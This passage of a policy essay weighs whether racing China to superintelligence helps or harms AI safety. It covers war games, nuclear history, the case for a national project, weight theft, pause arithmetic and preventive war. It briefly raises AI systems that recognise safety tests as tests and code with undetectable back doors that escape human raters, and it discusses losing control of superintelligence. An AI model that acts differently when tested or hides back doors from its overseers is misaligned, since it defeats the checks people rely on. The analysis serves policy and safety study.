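A national project might find it easier than a company to wait for a long laboratory study, because it would have no product to sell. But it would also have more reason to take risks, even if it had more money to spend on avoiding them. A company that comes second loses money and its engineers can find other jobs, while a government that believes in a decisive advantage thinks that coming second could mean losing its independence.

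Rival governments also have no authority above them to enforce common rules. Rendall and colleagues observe that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is much harder beyond the borders of a single state. Congress could bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the same rule, but it could not bind Beijing. They also point out that opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors, so the race between states makes it harder to regulate the race between companies.

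Much of the evidence above exists only because the companies work more or less in public. Outsiders can compare two versions of a policy and read a departing employee's reasons for leaving. In a classified project, an employee who explained a resignation in detail might face prosecution. A state could run a more careful project than any of these companies, but the public would have to rely on the state's own account of it.

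### What players do in war games

Nobody has seen states race to superintelligence, so some researchers have asked people to act it out. The largest body of experience comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games that they and other facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states and two play companies, and they decide what to develop and deploy as AI becomes more powerful.

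The company teams tended to talk about safety while neglecting it. No team delayed deploying a system for safety reasons, although pausing often helped when players tried it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and governments are hard to align.

No team delayed in any of the 43 games, which is a striking result. But the games weren't independent samples, because the same people designed the game and ran it. If they had been independent, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that teams would delay in fewer than about 7 per cent of such games. If the rules reward new capabilities every turn and punish carelessness only occasionally, players will learn to be careless, whatever they would do in office. Players also know that their lives aren't at risk. The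 findings rest on what facilitators observed, and no comparison group played the same game without a rival, so the games can't show how much of the neglect came from competition and how much from impatience to see what happens next.

The war games are better evidence of how a race can go wrong than of how often it will. The company teams' actions didn't match what they professed, even though there were no shareholders, salaries or real money at stake.

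RAND, an American research institute, has run exercises that come closer to the choice facing an American president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. They then hear that a leading American company believes it has already reached AGI and wants direct government support. They debate what to recommend to the President under a simulated national security adviser.

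Their recommendations depended on what they believed about the technology. Participants who thought that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal processes. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity favoured accelerating American work or countering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

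This is close to what Katzke and Futerman's argument predicts. Because people believed the winner would take everything, they favoured removing the procedures through which somebody might have told them to slow down. Normal government processes are slow partly because they let other departments object, and in this scenario a department might have objected that nobody had checked whether the new system was aligned.

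But the scenario assumes a race, because participants were told that China had a twelve-month programme, and China's actual intentions are one of the main points in dispute. Each run also ended once participants had given their advice, so they never faced the consequences. A real president would hear from lawyers, generals and members of Congress who had their own reasons to resist a shortcut.

Participants did show some caution. They doubted the technical claims on both sides and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an apparent breakthrough gave a lasting advantage. Officials who could do so might find that they had no need to hurry. But the assessment also takes time, and the participants most convinced of the advantage were the least willing to wait.

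### The atomic bomb

Supporters and critics of racing both cite the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that such comparisons can mislead. One difference she discusses is that a nuclear weapon does harm at once, when a president orders its use, while a model that a company releases may do harm later, through what millions of people do with it. Even so, two episodes from the project bear directly on whether racers neglect safety.

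The first case supports the racers. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air. If each reaction released enough energy to cause more, the reactions would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen. Calculations showed that very hot air would radiate heat away faster than fusion could replace it.

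*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is the best-known written version of the argument. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. They found it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread through the atmosphere, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence incomplete.

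So scientists who believed Germany might be ahead of them stopped in the middle of a world war to ask whether their invention could destroy the world. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would not have gone on if the chance had been above roughly three in a million. Bethe objected that there had never been any such chance, because ignition was impossible. If Compton's recollection is right, the 10 per cent risk in Katzke and Futerman's example is more than 30,000 times his limit.

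But the check took only a few people and some weeks of theory, and it delayed nobody who was building reactors or separating uranium. The result was also reassuring, so the project never had to choose between safety and beating Germany to the bomb. AI developers have no equation that compares the forces making a system safe with those making it dangerous, so they rely on tests, which the system may recognise as tests.

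Even good physicists with good equations could misjudge the size of a danger. In March 1954, during the later race for hydrogen bombs, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute little. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

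In the other episode, the Manhattan Project continued after its original reason, fear of a German bomb, was gone. In late November 1944, an American intelligence mission known as Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place ten weeks later. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than in the period after the surrender.

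Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why his colleagues stayed. Many were simply curious whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

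This case shows how readily people find a new purpose for a project. It isn't a clean example of a race continuing after its purpose had gone, because the war with Japan was a real reason to continue. By late 1944 the United States had built whole towns to produce the bomb's materials, and few people in authority wanted to learn that the money had been wasted. A project to build superintelligence would have similar momentum, and it would also have investors and suppliers. If an American programme began as an answer to a Chinese one, and its directors then discovered that the Chinese programme did not exist, they might continue anyway.

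The Americans also didn't learn that Germany was so far behind until more than two years after the army took over the project. For most of that time, they were relying on their own estimate of Germany's progress. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar doubt about China now, and suggest that some people who promote the idea of a race may be inflating the threat.

### Sharing the locks

Rivals in an arms race have sometimes taken safety measures and even told each other about them. From the mid-1950s the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe for its allies to use in wartime, often protected by little more than a few American guards. Members of Congress who toured the bases in late 1960 were alarmed. Engineers developed an electromechanical lock, the *permissive action link*, that kept a weapon from working until someone entered a code. Some commanders worried that the locks would fail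 in a war, but in June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for the weapons in Europe.

Despite the arms race, the Americans then wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea publicly at an arms-control conference in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of it.

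The locks came years after the weapons, so for most of a decade the United States relied on guards and luck. Some locks may also have provided no protection once installed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, the officers who feared being too slow satisfied the rule while removing its effect, and outsiders could not have detected this by asking whether the missiles had locks.

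Nuclear locks were also unusually easy to share. Knowing that a weapon has a lock does not help anyone build a stronger weapon, and an engineer who hears the idea can work out a version without further help. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that rivals can share simple safety devices this way, but need closer contact and more trust to transfer complicated ones. Alignment methods are mostly complicated, and many also make a system more useful. A technique that makes an AI follow instructions reliably is useful in laboratories, offices and armies, so a government in a race would hesitate to give it to its rival.

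## The claim that only a secure national project can afford alignment work

Under competition, AI companies have kept their cheaper safeguards but weakened the promises that might have forced them to stop. Critics of racing see this as a reason not to race, while some supporters conclude that a government should run the effort instead of companies. These supporters argue that only a secure national project, well ahead of China, could slow down when alignment required it. If they are right, a country that wants safe superintelligence should build that project and get ahead quickly.

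### The proponents' case

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI before he wrote *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *Superalignment*, he explains why he expects present methods to fail. Developers now train models partly by having people rate their answers, which works only while people can judge those answers. If an AI writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented, no human rater can tell whether the code contains a back door.

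He thinks researchers can solve this. They would first align systems somewhat more capable than people, for example by using AI assistants to point out suspicious lines of code. Those systems would then do the research needed to align their successors. But he fears AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less than a year, so the first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

A lead would give developers time to deal with this. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter, Aschenbrenner suggests that developers might have to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of their computing power to alignment. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead to do so, but a country two months ahead would have no margin. He and the critics therefore agree that a close race would be extremely dangerous, but disagree about whether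 getting further ahead is the remedy.

In *The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that companies can't provide the lead that alignment work needs. They have commercial reasons to hurry, and none could hold off a foreign intelligence service that made theft its top priority. He expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led effort with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He isn't confident the government would be competent, and recalls that its first uranium committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, after months of waiting.

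Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI researchers, for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), written for the company Gladstone AI. They argue that a long lead helps against whichever danger worries you most, because even loss of control is less likely if engineers have longer to invent control methods.

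They also give the critics considerable support. They spoke to 12 current or former researchers at frontier laboratories about the chance of losing control of superintelligence, and typical estimates ran from 10 to 80 per cent. They warn that competition would push a national project to deploy systems before anyone knew how to control them, and to respond to warning signs with superficial fixes. Building superintelligence without adequate control tools could create more problems than it solved, they say, and they want America to have the option of not building it at all.

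The combined case rests on five premises:

1. Private companies cannot keep out the spies of a determined state.
2. A rival that steals a model, or the ideas behind it, erases the lead.
3. Without a lead, no developer can afford to pause.
4. A single project under government would end the rivalry between companies.
5. A state can pay for safety work that companies cannot.

### Keeping out a state's spies

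There is good evidence that companies have been easy targets, although much of it is anonymous. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Lock Down the Labs* that they could barely defend themselves against amateur hackers. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone access the company's most valuable model and steal a copy undetected. By his account, managers knew about both flaws and left them unfixed for months. A thief would have taken the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and could then have run the model on any suitable chips.

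A 2024 report by RAND set out the security levels that people in the field now use. Level 3 should stop criminals and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations. Superintelligence would need level 5, which means keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, inspecting devices routinely, formally verifying the design of key hardware, and masking the electrical and other signals that a spy can use to reconstruct what a computer is doing.

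Nobody has done this for a large AI data centre. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the necessary security as unprecedented. An expert who works with the laboratories told Harris and Harris that even level 4 would take 18 months to two years. Level 5 would almost certainly require new buildings, partly because the servers must be well away from the walls. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project with more than 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers and national security, is developing a technical roadmap.

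All this supports the premise about companies, but a government project would have to meet the same standard. Its advantages would include classified knowledge of how states attack and the legal power to vet and monitor staff. But the original Manhattan Project had those powers too, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

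A government could also protect companies without merging them. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest that the US government might provide strong security for several projects or require them to have it. They expect a single project to have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but also to provoke more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would.

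Racing makes theft harder to prevent. Special forces operators described to Harris and Harris an attack costing no more than $30,000 that could close a $2 billion data centre for six months or longer. A fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but other weaknesses would remain. After a successful attack, the project would have to wait for repairs and lose ground, or move its model to a less secure site where spies could steal it. Harris and Harris concede in a footnote that a country outside a race would not face this choice, because it could lock the weights away and wait, which is relatively easy.

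### What a thief gains

Harris and Harris write that until the laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". A thief may end up ahead of the laboratory it stole from, because it can combine the stolen model with its own discoveries and still has the money it would have spent on training. Some of their interviewees thought that China would probably wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, copy its work, sabotage the original and finish first.

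This is also an argument against hurrying. If China soon obtains each American advance, a faster American programme speeds up both countries without lengthening anyone's lead. Harris and Harris accept the point and say that the project should advance towards superintelligence only after it has secured the research. A government that followed their advice would have to hold back its best laboratories while builders finished the new data centres, and a director with a mandate to win seems unlikely to do that.

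Theft would not always erase the whole lead. A stolen model still needs chips to run, so the country with more chips could get more out of the same weights. If the United States could run a million copies of an automated researcher and China could run 200,000, China would have researchers of the same quality but only a fifth as many. A stolen model also goes out of date if its original owner keeps improving it. An owner that pauses for safety loses this protection, because the thief can keep improving the stolen copy during the pause. Theft therefore does the most damage to a careful developer, which is what proponents want the national project to be.

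Ideas are harder to guard than weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. RAND has since proposed five security levels for these insights, which exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Strict vetting would reduce leaks, but the project would also lose talent. A senior researcher at one laboratory said that well over half of frontier researchers were foreign-born.

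A rival can also train its own system on the answers it gets as an ordinary paying customer, a method called *distillation*. According to bayesiansapien's summary in *My Bets on Open Models, Mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an analyst of open models, thinks distillation helps Chinese laboratories achieve high test scores, but that closed models remain more robust and more useful in unfamiliar situations. Distillation may therefore copy the test results better than the underlying ability.

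Level 5 security does not prevent distillation. A national project could prevent it by selling nothing, but it would then lose revenue and user feedback. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on that feedback.

### One Western project or several

At present no single American developer can use the American lead over China for safety work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models of similar strength, so a company that paused for four months would fall behind the other two well before it fell behind China. Aschenbrenner makes this point when he says that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to use their lead for safety. A merger would solve the problem because one organisation could then decide when to pause.

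A law that bound all three companies could also solve it. Aschenbrenner replies that regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but that during an intelligence explosion the facts would change every week and officials would face decisions more like those made in a war. This is a good objection to a detailed rulebook, but it is less convincing against a simple rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a licence, because an official could withhold a licence as quickly as a project director could cancel a training run.

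Another argument for having fewer projects is that each one is a separate chance of disaster. But the projects would use similar methods, so if alignment failed in one, it would probably fail in the others. Merging them would then reduce the risk much less than if their failures were independent.

Hadshar and Davidson think centralising American AI development could either help or hurt the US in its race with China. Pooling the companies' computing power would speed up American work and might lengthen the lead. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas, and China might respond by pooling its own resources, perhaps more efficiently. Teams within the American project might also compete with one another. They tentatively think centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain this is.

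They also point out that competition has some safety benefits. Rival companies examine each other's systems, and they publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors. A merged project would have no domestic competitor to criticize its tests, and secrecy would keep out most other reviewers.

Harris and Harris partly answer this. They report that some laboratories use their policy teams to filter what the government hears, and that researchers are often not allowed to raise concerns with officials. They propose that the project's overseers talk to researchers directly, with legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. Officials might then know more than they did in 2025, though independent scientists would know less.

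### Who pays for the safety work

Companies have a commercial reason to do some alignment work, because nobody wants to buy a model that insults customers or deletes their files. They have much less reason to study how to control a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Such control might also take a lot of computing power. Aschenbrenner suggests that monitoring AI systems may take as much as running them. A company that did this would have half its chips left for customers. A state could accept the loss more easily, since it has no customers who might leave.

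But even a rich state would struggle to pay for everything. Harris and Harris cite forecasts that the largest data-centre companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, equal to almost a fifth of the American government's discretionary budget. They propose that private investors keep funding more capable AI in return for profits from any model the project can sell securely. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

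Investors would still want products, so this plan would bring much of the commercial pressure into the national project. Rivals could also distil the models behind those products. And if the government pays only for security, control and oversight, it could fund that work at private companies, or at universities with access to the companies' models. So the premise strongly supports public funding, but gives less support to public control.

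One advantage of public control over a grant is that a project director could order half the chips moved from capability research to alignment in an afternoon. Congress could require companies to set aside a share of their computing power for alignment, but in Gan's model the companies put all the rest into racing. A director told to win the race might do the same.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that the state-proof security proponents want would greatly slow the safety research they want to protect, along with capabilities research. On an isolated network, for example, a researcher might need approval to bring in ordinary software, and a colleague elsewhere could not repeat the experiment. If security slowed both kinds of research equally, researchers would have more months with each model but get less done each month. The balance between safety and capability would hardly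 change, and the project would lose part of its lead.

### How large the lead is

Nobody can measure the American lead directly. The gap between the best closed models and the best *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, is a rough guide because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average at three months.

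Other measures give a longer lead. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The second figure may be more reliable, because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen. In *What comes next with open models*, Lambert says the gap has been between six and 18 months throughout the history of these models.

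These figures don't settle how far ahead an American national project would be. Its lead could be longer than they suggest, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, or shorter, because Chinese companies may be holding some back too. Still, the estimates are well below the two years that Aschenbrenner called a healthy lead, and the lowest are close to the two months that he said would leave no margin.

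The lead may grow if AI speeds up the leader's own AI research. Insiders at frontier laboratories told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their laboratory's code by February 2025, and they expected the share to reach three-quarters by the end of that year. The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster research goes. But if, for example, a leader started four months ahead and advanced at twice its rival's speed for a year, it would finish 16 months ahead, because it would make 24 months of progress at the rival's pace while the rival made 12.

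Proponents can reasonably hope for something like this, but it depends on the rival not speeding up in the same way. Chinese laboratories can also use AI in their research, and anyone who stole the leader's best model would have the main cause of the leader's acceleration. Faster progress also halves the time available to study each level of capability, so the project would have more need to use up its longer lead.

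### How long a pause could last

Suppose an American project is nine months ahead of China when its researchers decide that the next model would be too dangerous to build. They stop until they have solved the problem, which may take three, nine or 18 months, and China carries on in the meantime.

| Illustrative case | Time until China draws level | Safety needs 3 months | Safety needs 9 months | Safety needs 18 months |
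|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, China's pace unchanged | 9 months | 6 months left | Nothing left | 9 months short |
| China's pace doubles | 4.5 months | 1.5 months left | 4.5 months short | 13.5 months short |
| Theft on the first day, with a month to get the model running | 1 month | 2 months short | 8 months short | 17 months short |

The proponents' plan works well in the top left of the table, where alignment takes three months and nobody steals anything. The project can finish the work and still be six months ahead, so a lead does help safety in this case. But if alignment takes nine months, the project uses up its whole lead, and if it takes 18, no lead that anyone has measured would be enough.

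A long pause also gives spies more time. If they have a 5 per cent chance of stealing the model each month, their chance of success is about 14 per cent over three months, 37 per cent over nine and 60 per cent over 18. The projects with the hardest alignment problem would therefore need the best security as well as the longest lead.

Slowing down instead of stopping would make the lead last longer. If the project ran at half speed while China's pace stayed the same, China would need 18 months to close the nine-month gap. In that time, the American system would have advanced by another nine months of progress. That would help if the researchers needed somewhat better models to study, but if the next model was too dangerous to build, the project would have built it anyway.

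The project could also use the spare months to stop China from building a misaligned system, which it would still have to do after aligning its own. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to wait until its rivals can see that they have lost, then offer them a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects. American negotiators might secure this deal if they had a six-month lead, but without a lead they would have little to persuade China that it had lost.

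If alignment takes longer than the project's lead lasts, the project needs some way to slow its rival, such as an agreement. The premise that nobody can pause without a lead is too strong, because two evenly matched countries could both stop if each could see that the other had. Aschenbrenner thinks this is fanciful because a country that secretly broke the agreement might win within months. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They wrote that checking such an agreement would require monitoring devices built into chips, which were years away, though they would like a national project to help develop them.

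*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner neglects the option of a pause and is too pessimistic about working with other countries. His own figures partly support this criticism. A lead of a few months isn't enough if alignment takes years, so a government that rules out agreements is betting that it can solve alignment within its lead. The alternative is to slow China by force or sabotage. Harris and Harris recommend this as a central part of the project, but it carries an obvious risk of war.

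### Whether the project would spend its lead

A project with a nine-month lead might never use it for alignment work. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner imagines that alignment tests are ambiguous and a three-month delay would help researchers understand them. Then the project receives intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He asks what the project should do but gives no answer, saying only that such decisions need a serious chain of command.

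Any time the project spends on safety reduces the lead it is relying on to win the race. Aschenbrenner argues that if progress is very fast, a lead of only months could be militarily decisive. A director who believes this has good reason to preserve the lead. If the project is nine months ahead and the director thinks it needs a six-month lead to be sure of winning, only three months are available for alignment.

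The director also won't know how long the lead is. Suppose American intelligence estimates it at three to 15 months, with nine as the best guess. A director whose job is to avoid losing will plan for three. Better spying on China would narrow the range, and Harris and Harris make this a priority. But published estimates of the gap already range from three to 18 months, even for models that anyone can download and test.

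Politics would add to the pressure. Hadshar and Davidson note that if the government centralised AI development to beat China, it might find it harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a longer lead than companies would have had. A president who had asked Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars to win a race would have to explain why the project had paused.

Aschenbrenner's complaint about companies also applies to a national project. He wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make large sacrifices for safety. He wants officials to treat the decision to begin the next generation of superintelligence as seriously as the decision to launch a military operation. That would be better than treating it like a product launch. But governments have launched military operations on poor evidence when they thought waiting was worse, and during a race they would constantly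 have that reason to proceed.

Harris and Harris have a more specific proposal. Major decisions would need approval from several leaders, representing strategy, security and control. An expert on AI control would also report directly to the head of the project and have some authority over what it builds and deploys. But Harris and Harris don't say how many leaders must agree. The leader responsible for control could stop a training run if all three had to approve it, but if two were enough, the other two could always outvote that person, and both have strong reasons to worry about China.

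Another approach is to set the conditions for halting development in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends clear risk thresholds beyond which development must halt. The project would have to report at regular intervals and whenever its computing power passed a set amount or a model showed a worrying new ability. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause. Harris and Harris also want the power to halt development to be established well before anyone needs it, for use if there is a serious security breach, control looks too difficult, or oversight is failing.

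Such a rule is easier to agree on early, before anyone knows how close the race will be. But a director who can waive the threshold is not bound by it. Congress could strengthen the threshold by funding each new generation of AI only after an independent body had certified the previous one. The project could also divide the codes needed to start a large training run among several people, including one who worked for the certifying body.

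The rule's wording would matter as much as its enforcement. A rule to pause "if the lead is long enough" would stop applying whenever an intelligence report was alarming. A reliable rule would have to depend on the evidence about safety and apply even when China was a week behind. A project under that rule could still try hard to stay ahead, but it would have to accept that it might lose, so it would no longer have a mandate to win. The proponents' safety case depends on such a project, but their warnings about what would happen if China won make it difficult to imagine a government setting one up.

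Even a safety rule written into law could be repealed in an emergency. Aschenbrenner cites March 2020, when Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks of the first serious alarm about Covid, to show how fast the government can act when officials are frightened. A Congress that can create a national project that quickly could repeal its safety rule just as quickly if intelligence agencies reported that China was about to win.

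## War with a rival and concentrated power at home

Even a national project that kept perfect control of its AI could leave the country less secure. A rival might start a war to stop the project, or the people running it might use the AI against their fellow citizens. Both dangers grow with the decisive advantage the country is racing to gain.

### Why the losing side might attack first

China's nuclear deterrent works only while China has missiles that an American first strike could not destroy. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritize weapons that would survive a first strike, because a country that is sure it can retaliate has no reason to fire early.

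A superintelligence that could find every Chinese submarine and mobile launcher would remove that assurance. Chinese leaders who expected this would know that they might lose the ability to threaten the United States within a year, so they would have to act before the system was finished.

A full nuclear exchange would be as bad for China as submission, so Katzke and Futerman expect a smaller attack. China might use hackers, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and hope to keep the war limited. The non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman also cite the Intelligence Rising war games, in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, though the players risked nothing by fighting.

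In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but these were close to Iran, which was already in conflict with the United States. A Chinese attack on a project in the American interior would be far harder and far more provocative.

### The espionage dilemma

China could also try to steal the project's work, a less drastic step than bombing it. Katzke and Futerman argue that this puts the United States in a dilemma. If spying works, China keeps pace and the American lead disappears, but if it fails, China may decide that only force is left. Better security therefore makes theft less likely but an attack more likely, and concentrating the work at one guarded site also gives an enemy a single target.

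The Manhattan Project is an example of spying that worked. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, a younger physicist, separately passed bomb designs to Moscow, and Stalin knew about the weapon well before President Truman hinted at it in July 1945. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, nearly four years after it actually tested one. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, since it still had to find uranium and build reactors. But this history illustrates only half of the dilemma, because the Soviet Union would have had no practical way to bomb Los Alamos if its spies had failed.

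The most dangerous case may be one in which a rival learns that a project is about to succeed but cannot steal the project itself. The news is easier to steal, because one worried official can pass on a date in a sentence. Beijing might then learn that it had six months left without gaining any means of catching up.

Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work, and then put it to better use. If the theft succeeded completely in this way, it would defeat the purpose of racing, though that would be much better than a war.

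### Three ways to avoid a war

Katzke and Futerman think a race might avoid war under three conditions: Chinese ignorance, American secrecy and Chinese confidence of winning. They doubt that any of these would hold.

If China does not recognise the stakes of superintelligence, the United States has no one to race. This may be close to the truth today. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. But China would find an American crash programme hard to overlook, especially when its supporters publish essays about overcoming nuclear deterrents, so racing would tend to end the ignorance that made it safe.

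Katzke and Futerman think that energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal a secret project. Hiding it could be dangerous even if it worked. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the main risk is a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals have. She suggests that a faster but more open race might be more stable.

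The best argument that speed could help keep the peace is that a shorter period of confusion leaves less time for a fatal mistake. But this argument depends on openness, and a country seeking a decisive advantage has strong reasons to conceal its progress. A secret race would have the speed that Kreps recommends without the transparency that is supposed to make it safe.

The hope of winning would restrain China only if the race were close. This is the most serious problem for the proponents' plan, because a longer American lead gives China less reason to wait and see who wins.

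The three conditions leave out some simpler reasons for restraint. China might know exactly what was coming and still not attack, because it expected the attack to fail or feared the American response.

### Whether an attack would pay

A *preventive attack* is one that a state launches to stop a rival from becoming stronger, before the rival has threatened to strike. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND study, concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. According to Clark's summary of the study in *Import AI 430* (2025), the decision to attack depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

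An example with invented numbers shows how these fit together. Suppose China's leaders think nuclear war and American domination would be equally bad, and that a strike has an even chance of stopping the American project and a 15 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. If they see a 60 per cent chance of American domination when they do nothing, a strike cuts their total risk of disaster from 60 per cent to about 40, so attacking looks safer. If they put the chance of domination at only 15 per cent, a strike raises their total risk from 15 per cent to about 21, and they will wait.

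The threshold is about 26 per cent. If the Americans spread their work over many protected data centres, so that a strike had only a 20 per cent chance of success, the threshold would rise to about 47 per cent. RAND recommends this dispersal, but it is hard to combine with the isolated, closely guarded sites that proponents want as a defence against spies.

History suggests that leaders are usually cautious when the target can hit back. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three target countries had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials considered the same in 1969, but neither country attacked. But none of these leaders expected to lose their own nuclear deterrent if they did nothing.

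That exception matters because the RAND analysis finds the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first mover's lead to last. These beliefs also motivate a race, so the low overall estimate is only partly reassuring to supporters of racing. If they convince both governments that they are right about superintelligence, they create the conditions in which an attack is most likely.

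Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, plausibly because a state that already has AGI knows its value, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly can only forecast it. The country most tempted to start a war might therefore be the one that wins the race. An American government that reached AGI first might bomb Chinese data centres to keep China from following, while China still had its nuclear weapons.

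James Fearon disputes the premise of these arguments. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence only by allowing a perfect first strike or a near-perfect defence, and that it probably can't provide either. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten missile submarines, and the attempts were independent, the chance of sinking them all would be about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would survive to destroy several cities. Nobody could test the plan beforehand, and a superintelligence could not measure its chance of success.

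The threatened country also has many ways to respond, even without AGI of its own. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys and choose its routes at random. If its submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, it could move them into large lakes. If its enemy had a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities. Fearon admits that this rearmament would bring dangers of its own, and hidden bombs in cities would be unlikely to make anyone safer.

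If Fearon is right, a well-informed China would have less reason to attack and the United States would have less reason to race. But China would act on what its leaders believed. Mueller stresses that beliefs about AGI may matter more than the facts, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a transition to superintelligence lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden breakthrough might not, but one would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

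### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rivals make the threat of interference explicit, so that nobody tries to win the race. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would expect the others to sabotage any project that sought sole control of superintelligence, so none would attempt one.

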